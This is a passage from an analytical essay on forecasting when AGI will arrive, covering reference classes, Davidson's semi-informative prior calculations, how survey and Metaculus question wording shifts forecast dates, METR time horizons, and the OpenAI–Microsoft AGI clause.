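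The length of time a problem has gone unsolved is also a poor guide to how soon machines will solve it. Whether someone had already worked out part of a solution may matter more. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem solved. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that he knew of no similar starting point for the second half of the problem, and guessed that its solution was "pretty far off".

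These results are strong evidence that AI can now do some of the hardest reasoning people do, but weaker evidence about work without an exact goal. An AI system can propose thousands of flawed proofs before it finds a correct one, and Lean will reject every flawed one. As Hindustan Times points out, medicine and materials science have no comparable check. Nor can a computer certify that a business plan is good. A forecaster should therefore expect faster progress on tasks with reliable automatic checks than on tasks without them.

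Like deep learning, the new proofs also succeeded before people fully understood them. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument Claude worked out. Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Mathematicians had hoped that solving these problems would teach them why the answers were true, but they got the answers first. If AI systems can find a proof that nobody understands, they might also help to build AGI before anybody has a theory of it.

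### The cases that lists leave out

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from cases such as life and the stars that claims of ineffability have "an extremely poor track record in the sciences". But a list of overturned verdicts can't show how often such verdicts are wrong. Suppose experts have declared 100 goals out of reach and people later achieved 20 of them. An author could easily list ten of those mistakes, and the list would look the same if people had achieved 90.

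Some problems were rightly judged beyond reach. For more than two thousand years, people tried to square the circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straight edge to draw a square with the same area as a given circle. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop reading proposed solutions. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that the task is impossible by showing that π is not a solution of the kind of equation that can be solved with those tools. His proof applies only to those two tools, and Archimedes had already squared the circle using a spiral. The Academy also stopped reading designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one.

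Other goals are possible but have not been achieved. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control energy from nuclear fusion within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy from a capsule after hitting it with 2 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No power station yet sells electricity from fusion, even though physicists have understood since the 1930s how fusion powers the stars and it is clear what a working power station would have to do.

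Some disputes over definitions have never been settled. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species. The most familiar one, a group whose members can breed with one another, doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Biologists also haven't agreed on a definition of life, and viruses are a standard hard case. Yet biologists have discovered how heredity works and learned to edit genes without settling either question. Such cases rarely appear on lists of famous verdicts because they have no dramatic ending, but they may be the closest match for the dispute over defining intelligence. If so, people could still be arguing about the word long after machines can do most human work.

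Selection affects reports about AI too. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 groups of results it released in October, and its September attempt on six prize problems produced one announced solution. These figures are impressive, but someone who sees only the successes will overestimate how often the system solves the problems it tries. Human claims need the same caution. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, a mathematician working without AI released a second proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge's. Within days, people using AI had found potential problems in that second proof.

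### Tests for a fair comparison

A forecaster can check a proposed set of comparisons in five ways:

- *Choose the rule before the cases.* The rule might be "every new source of energy that a major government funded for at least ten years". The forecaster should then include every case that fits, including those that failed and those that are unfinished.
- *Match the achievement.* If the forecast is about building AGI, the past cases should be things that people tried to build. Shannon's definition and Kirchhoff's discovery belong in a forecast about measuring or explaining intelligence.
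- *Match the finishing line.* It should be about as easy to tell when people had succeeded in the past cases as it will be for AGI. Conjectures fail this test unless the forecaster first gives AGI a much more exact statement.
- *Ask why people were pessimistic.* Lindemann had a proof, whereas Rutherford knew only that one method didn't work. Most pessimism about AGI is closer to Rutherford's, because the proofs that it is impossible or intractable depend on assumptions that don't fit real AI development.
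- *Compare the effort.* A few mathematicians thinking about a conjecture in their spare time are a poor guide to an industry that spends billions of dollars. The forecaster should also ask whether people in the past cases already had part of the route.

Nuclear power does fairly well on most of these tests. It was an engineering goal, an expert (Rutherford) had dismissed it, and it depended on an idea that nobody had yet had. But almost any rule that includes it would also include fusion. Physicists worked out the basic science of both in the 1930s, and governments paid for both. The first fission reactor ran four years after chemists split uranium, while engineers have been trying to build a commercial fusion power station for more than seventy years. A forecaster who uses both cases will get a much wider range of dates than one who uses only fission.

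## Turning a comparison into a probability

A forecaster who has found fair comparisons for AGI, perhaps fission and fusion power, still has to turn them into a probability, such as the chance that AGI is built by 2036. Davidson made the fullest attempt to do this. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth summer study, and has since heard only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI. This person knows nothing about chess computers or chatbots, so their forecast must rely on the record of failure and what they know about other research.

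### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by attempts gives 100%, even after only three sunrises. For AGI, the same division gives 0%, however long people have tried without success. Laplace's rule avoids both answers by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

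To apply the rule to AGI, we can count each year since 1956 as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. Adding the imaginary pair gives one success in 66 observations, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failure is 65/66 in that year, 66/67 in the year after, and so on. Multiplying these for the sixteen years to 2036 gives 65/81, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

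Davidson thinks this is too high because, before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, even though ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%, though nothing about the research has changed.

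In his example of the same mistake, someone sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses it will stand for about another month. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* partly defends the guess, since a person who had never seen a building would have nothing better to go on. But AGI forecasters do have something better, because they have seen plenty of other research projects.

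### A lower starting point

Davidson solves this by adding more imaginary failures. The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success in the first year, as judged before anyone has tried. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. If we set it at 1/N instead, we start with one imaginary success, which Davidson calls a *virtual success*, and N − 1 imaginary failures.

After n real failures, we have one success in N + n observations. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(N + n), and the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). To find the chance of failing for k years in a row, we multiply:

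(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+k−2)/(N+n+k−1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (N+n−1)/(N+n+k−1). The chance of at least one success in those k years is 1 minus this, or

k / (N + n + k − 1).

| First-trial probability | Years failed (n) | Years ahead (k) | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 64 | 16 | 16/81 = 20% |
| 1/300 | 64 | 16 | 16/379 = 4.2% |
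| 1/300 | 70 | 10 | 10/379 = 2.6% |

The first two results match Davidson's. The third is for 2027 to 2036, assuming 2026 ends without AGI. It is lower mainly because it covers fewer years, as the chance for a single year fell only from 1/364 to 1/370.

The formula gives little support to people who argue that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for seventy years. Seventy failures reduce an annual chance of 1/300 to 1/370, and an annual chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1070. Anyone who gives AGI a tiny chance in the next decade must have thought it extremely hard from the start or have other evidence.

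The failures lower optimistic estimates much more than pessimistic ones. If we start with one virtual success in 1956, the chance of success from 2021 to 2036 is at most 20%, however high the first-trial probability.

### Four reference classes

The forecast now depends mostly on N. Davidson sets it with four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | His view of its relevance |
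|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
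| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, he lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of success within a century. His optimistic estimate is 50% within fifty years. He sets the lower limit at about 3% within a century because he thinks anything less would be too dismissive of a serious field.

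The second class is a check on the method. Scientists are also trying to build other transformative technologies, and if we gave each a high chance of arriving soon, we would have to expect an implausible number of them. Davidson assumes that there are ten such technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in a decade.

Davidson uses the third class, transformative technologies, to answer people who find AGI unrealistic because its effects would be so large. AGI would belong to this class, so it can't be more likely than transformative technology in general. He assumes that there have been two such transformations in history and that they are more likely in years of faster technological progress. He admits that there may be no past case with an impact comparable to AGI's.

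The figure for conjectures is their 117-year half-life converted to an annual probability. Davidson had better data for this class than for any other, but he doubted that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, which would presumably point to much lower values.

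The two energy technologies show how much the choice of cases matters. Fission took four years, and researchers have worked on fusion for about seventy years without success. Together they give one success in about 75 years of trying, or a first-trial probability of roughly 1/75. The formula then gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. Leaving out fusion would raise the first-trial probability to 1/4 and nearly double the forecast, to 19%. With only two cases, neither forecast deserves much trust.

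Readers can easily lose sight of this input among the mathematics. The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by criticizing papers that scatter their key assumptions. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise helpful guide, mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a year. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made the chance by 2036 about 15%.

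### Virtual successes, start dates and trials

Davidson's method has three other inputs. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly the forecaster gives up the starting estimate. In general, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years have passed without success. With one virtual success, the next year's chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110. That would suit someone who had seen many very similar projects and was confident about how hard this one was. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/1100. Davidson considers values between 0.5 and 1 the most reasonable. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

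The start date determines how many failures to count. A forecaster could start in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as Davidson thinks a human brain uses. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. A forecaster could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then. This lowers the chance to 0.2%, but it gives an ancient year as much weight as a year of modern research. Davidson therefore gives early years less weight, based on population, economic growth or technological progress. The period before 1956 then counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is about 3%.

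Changing what counts as a trial makes more difference. A trial could instead be each 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. Davidson uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. He assumes that his estimate of 1/300 suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, whereas AI research was growing at about 11%. Each year of AI research therefore has about two and a half times as many trials as a year at the average rate. The 64 years of failure then count as 160 and the next 16 as 40, so the formula gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

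A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. Davidson expected computing to become about a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to rise from under $5 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. Many trials would therefore occur in a short time. His central estimate with this definition is 15%, partly because he gives half the weight to a late start date.

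### Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible

So far, the method assumes that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Suppose instead that a forecaster in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible. Every failure should raise that probability, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible but not if it is possible.

If AGI is possible, the chance of n failures in a row from the start is (N − 1)/(N + n − 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is impossible is then

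0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (N − 1)/(N + n − 1)).

With N = 100 and n = 64, the fraction is 99/163, or 0.61, and the probability of impossibility rises from 20% to 29%. Under Laplace's rule, the fraction is 1/65, and the probability rises to 94%. Davidson later gave that last figure as 92%, but the formula, which reproduces the values in his report, gives 94%.

| First-trial probability | Probability in 2020 that AGI is impossible | AGI by 2036, if certainly possible | AGI by 2036, starting from 20% impossible |
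|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The most optimistic starting point now produces the lowest forecast. A forecaster who expected AGI almost immediately, but allowed that it might be impossible, must conclude after 64 failed trials that it probably is impossible. That conclusion reflects the original optimism more than any fact about AGI. Davidson treats such large updates as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

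The starting figure of 20% is only an example, and the published arguments that AGI is impossible justify something closer to 1%. If we start from 1% with N = 300, 64 failures raise the probability to 1.2%. The record of failure therefore gives a forecaster little reason to shift probability to "never".

### A forecast that ignores progress in AI

For his central estimate, Davidson combined these versions of the method, giving 30% of the initial weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. This produced the 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The simplest version, with yearly trials and N = 300, gives almost the same figure for 2100 (80/443, or 18%).

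These numbers are priors, probabilities to hold before looking at the most relevant evidence. Davidson said people who trusted evidence about what AI systems could do, or how fast they were improving, should rely less on his figures.

He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, and by his definition it hadn't. But much of what has happened since 2021 suggests a higher probability. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending had already passed Davidson's low assumption for 2036. By 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures and learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. The spending affects only the trials based on computing power, and the achievements don't enter the calculation at all. A forecaster who quoted 4.6% today as the chance of AGI by 2036 would be ignoring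 most of what people have learned about AI since Davidson wrote.

The prior can still be a starting point for an update. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. Suppose the progress since 2021 was three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The odds then become 3 to 21, or about 13%. A ratio of ten would give 10 to 21, or about 32%. Both ratios are invented for illustration, but two forecasters who accept the same prior can argue about the right one, which is a more specific disagreement than whether AGI is "close". Including growth in computing power in the update would risk counting it twice, because Davidson's prior already includes a forecast of it.

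### Whether research is a series of trials

Research doesn't look much like a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because the computers and ideas that later work depended on didn't exist yet. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that affects every later year, and called the resulting prior "useless".

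Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it hardly affects the result. One remedy is to start counting later, for instance in 1966 if success was impossible for the first ten years. Another is to divide AGI into several parts and require researchers to complete them all. He tried this while keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years the same. With N = 300, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two parts and 6.9% for a hundred, because success became less likely in the early years and more likely in later ones. When researchers had to complete the parts in order, the annual chance of success was again very low at first, but after about fifty years it was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

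He also points out that we can drop the trials and use the method to choose a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. With N = 300 and one virtual success, for example, the distribution gives a 25% chance that AGI takes less than a century of effort, a 50% chance of less than three centuries and a 20% chance of more than twelve. A forecaster can judge whether those figures are reasonable without believing that each year is like a coin toss.

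This answers the objection that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, because the first-trial probability is then just a number that sets the shape of the distribution. But Davidson's models with several parts match the simple one only because he doesn't specify how many parts are left, so there could be just one. In a separate calculation, he assumed that people had worked on every remaining part since 1956 and used Laplace's optimistic starting point. One remaining part gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, two give 4% and three give 0.8%.

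These lower figures depend on the parts being independent, meaning that success with one is no evidence about the others. Under this model, even if people had finished 997 parts out of 1,000, the last three would still count as very hard. But a method that solves one problem often helps with the next, as training by gradient descent did for language, images and games. So the weakness of yearly trials matters most to forecasters who think they know what is missing. If they share Benson-Tilsen's view that AGI needs several more ideas, and think those ideas are largely unrelated, they should expect AGI later than Davidson's simple model predicts. This reason for a later date doesn't apply if they think one general method will supply most of what is missing.

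### What counts as a failure

The calculation uses only one fact about the results of AI research, which is that nobody has built AGI yet. We can't tell whether that is true without a definition of AGI. Under Davidson's definition, we can be fairly confident that it is, partly because the definition requires AGI to cost no more than a human. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost far more per game than the human players were paid, so it would have failed that condition even on a task it did very well.

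If the definition were a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the run of failures would already be over. Some people claim that AGI has arrived. A forecaster who is unsure whether current systems meet the chosen definition can't just enter n = 70. For example, if there is a 10% chance that they do, the probability of AGI by 2036 is at least 10%, whatever the formula gives for the remaining years.

The definition should affect N as well, because some definitions set a harder milestone than others. But Davidson admits that his judgements about reference classes are too rough to reflect small changes in the definition. Someone using OpenAI's definition might well choose the same 1/300 as someone using his. Their forecasts would then be identical, even though one milestone could arrive years before the other.

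Recording each year as a success or a failure also leaves out how close people came to succeeding. A year that ends with a machine that can do every job but one counts as a failure, just like 1957.

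## Wording a forecast that can be resolved without a formal definition

To count failures, a forecaster has to know what would have counted as a success. This requires a question that people with different views of AI will answer the same way when the date arrives (forecasters call this *resolving* the question), but not a formal measure of intelligence. Many published AGI forecasts don't meet this standard, and seemingly minor changes in wording have moved the median date by decades.

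### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

The survey asked in two ways when machines would be able to do everything people do. In the task question, which 1,714 researchers answered, "high-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the occupation question, which 774 answered, "full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

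The researchers expected full automation of occupations much later than machines that can do every task. Yet occupations consist largely of tasks, so such machines should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The table gives the year by which each round's combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
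| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 date for occupations as 122 years away. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. After removing those it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts included 1,580 people in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite. The answers were also 21 months old when published, so 2042 does not represent researchers' views in late 2026.

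Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

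Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect people to have machines that do everything better than they can and then leave them unused for generations. Probably few do, since different people answered the two questions. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap between the answers must come mostly from the wording and the surrounding questions rather than from who answered.

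The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. On the task question, the median was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for people who gave probabilities. AI Impacts gave the two forms equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves requires further judgement.

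Forecasts for "nearly every" task and "every" task can differ by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and the same chance that it could do 99% of them within 50 years.

A clearly worded forecast can still be wrong. The 2023 survey also asked when AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years later. People may argue over details of that proof, but the question's wording can't explain an error this large.

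### Two definitions on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can give a probability for a question with published rules. Two of its questions define AGI as a single system that passes every test on a list.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, with judges trying to expose the machine |
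| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
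| Median date | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The medians come from Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026, when each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The model car task probably accounts for part of the four-year difference, because it requires a robot with skilful hands.

The weaker set of tests looks easy for a system that can prove famous conjectures. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4.5 "decisively passed the Turing test in 2025", and that the achievement barely made the news. But a company that trains its models on much of the internet can hardly show that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. Somebody also has to test the system on an old video game under the stated conditions. The median of 2028 is therefore partly a forecast of when people will run the tests and how strictly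 Metaculus will read the rules.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the stricter question, later called it out of date and proposed a single, harder Turing test. The test lasts at least two hours, and both the judges and the human participants are experts on how AI systems fail. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. The proposal is exact, but it tests whether a machine can hide how it differs from people. A system could do every office job better than people and still fail because it was recognisably strange.

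### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute uses judges instead of a list of tests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. In spring 2026, the institute asked for the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

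The institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so citing 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not would be a misquotation. That person's overall probability would reach 50% some years later, when the conditional probability reached 62.5%.

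A panel is useful because nobody has to decide in 2026 how to test a lawyer's or an architect's work in 2045. Its members can use whatever evidence exists by then. But this makes the forecast about the members' opinions. They may apply the definition differently, or may not agree that AGI exists until years after it arrives. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will be slow to recognize it could therefore answer 2040. The panel could also change members or disband.

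Readers can also confuse a prediction about a panel with a prediction about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute once did so. It asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers can differ a lot. For example, an expert who is nearly certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will.

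### Narrower milestones

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and predict something they can measure, such as an AI system's *time horizon*. The research organisation METR estimates this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which the system has a 50% success rate. METR's estimates rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview three years later.

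The last figure is a lower bound because METR has almost run out of tasks that are long enough. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The question "When will a model reach a horizon of 200 hours?" is clear, but nobody can resolve it until METR or someone else builds longer tasks.

A time horizon also leaves out much of what employers need. A system fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. If a project consists of five 16-hour stages, and a system has an independent 50% chance at each and no second attempts, it completes the project about 3% of the time. Most jobs also involve colleagues, unclear goals and results that no program can score.

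The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put the doubling time of METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. To get from a doubling time to a date, a forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. As an illustration, start from 16 hours in March 2026:

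| Horizon assumed to be enough | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours (half a working year) | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | August 2029 | March 2032 |

The choice of horizon moves the date by 17 months with fast doubling and by 30 months with slow doubling. More data from METR can narrow the doubling time, but how long a horizon is enough depends on what programmers do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

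Questions about automation need careful wording even when they concern a single company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. That meets a loose reading of "AI does the coding" but not the AI Futures Project's definition, because Anthropic still needs programmers. Anthropic also grades its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It estimates that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, but in August 2026 AI did only 26% with just high-level human supervision. Either figure could answer "How much AI research has AI automated?"

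Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the ten-ability score by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, as Khoja and Hiscott report. A model can't reach that threshold without long-term memory storage, but graders may still disagree about its total score. A model that a company doesn't release, such as the one that produced OpenAI's October mathematics, doesn't count, however capable it is.

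Narrow questions also don't show who is right about AGI, at least in the short run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025. They disagree partly about whether better test scores will lead to large effects on research and the economy, and one year of scores can't settle that.

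### How much of the spread comes from wording

A brief forecast can still state what it means. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He forecasts adoption separately, and gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Readers can therefore tell that the 2034 date refers to what AI is able to do, and those who want to know about unemployment can use the adoption forecast.

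Here is how his date compares with the others:

| Milestone | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Public model above 95% on ten abilities | Khoja, October 2025 | End of 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | 2034 |
| Machines better at every task | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 2042 |
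| Panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines better at every occupation | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 2098 |

These dates span 70 years. Different people made the forecasts at different times, so we can't attribute the whole spread to wording. But two of the dates, 56 years apart, come from the same survey in the same month. A difference in wording can therefore produce most of a spread this wide without any disagreement about AI.

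An identically worded forecast question can mean different things to different people. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among staff at Anthropic, which ran the survey, the figures were 91% and over half. The much higher figure for a Nobel-level discovery shows that the staff are clearly more optimistic. The gap on the other question is harder to interpret, because "your own work" means programming for many of them and nursing or driving for many other people.

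### Whether AGI is already here

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that "by reasonable standards" AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and includes replies from other philosophers.

The commentary starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The four writers accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases, for example that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Because we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, the writers want us to judge machines the same way. They say current language models already exceed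 what we demand of people.

The replies to the commentary raise different problems for someone writing a forecast. Daniel Story points out that the commentary defines AGI by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for physical skills as bias towards humans. The commentary's example is an alien that communicates only by radio, which people would still call intelligent. Story answers that the alien might be intelligent but would not meet the commentary's definition of AGI if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks humans perform. A forecaster can settle this by specifying in one clause whether physical tasks count. Metaculus's stricter question includes a physical task, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical occupations.

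Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require a system to form its own goals in new situations and pursue them. The commentary replies that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, citing the Oracle of Delphi, who only answered when asked. A forecaster can also include autonomy in a question, for instance by requiring a system to run a small business for six months with no instructions after the first day.

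Tim Maudlin's objection is harder to put into a question. Legg and Hutter would accept an enormous table of stored answers as intelligent. Maudlin denies that it could be, however well it performed, so for him it also matters how a system produces its answers. No test of behaviour can settle this disagreement. It matters for a forecast of when machines will have minds like ours, but a forecast about jobs can leave it out because employers care mainly about results.

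The two sides could therefore agree about everything current systems can do. By the commentary's standard, general intelligence has already arrived. This is compatible with the panel's median of 2050, because outperforming top professionals in every non-physical occupation is a much higher standard than doing almost all cognitive tasks about as well as a person.

### The AGI clause in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

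Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was too vague to settle whether it had done so.

The companies revised the agreement on 28 October 2025. According to Scientific American, Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. Microsoft also gained rights through 2032 to models developed after AGI.

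The panel was a sensible addition because OpenAI had an interest in the answer. Its leaders can be quick to suggest that AGI is close. In September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that GPT-6 Astra might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The new terms settled who would decide and made less depend on the decision, but Scientific American points out that they didn't specify how the panel should decide.

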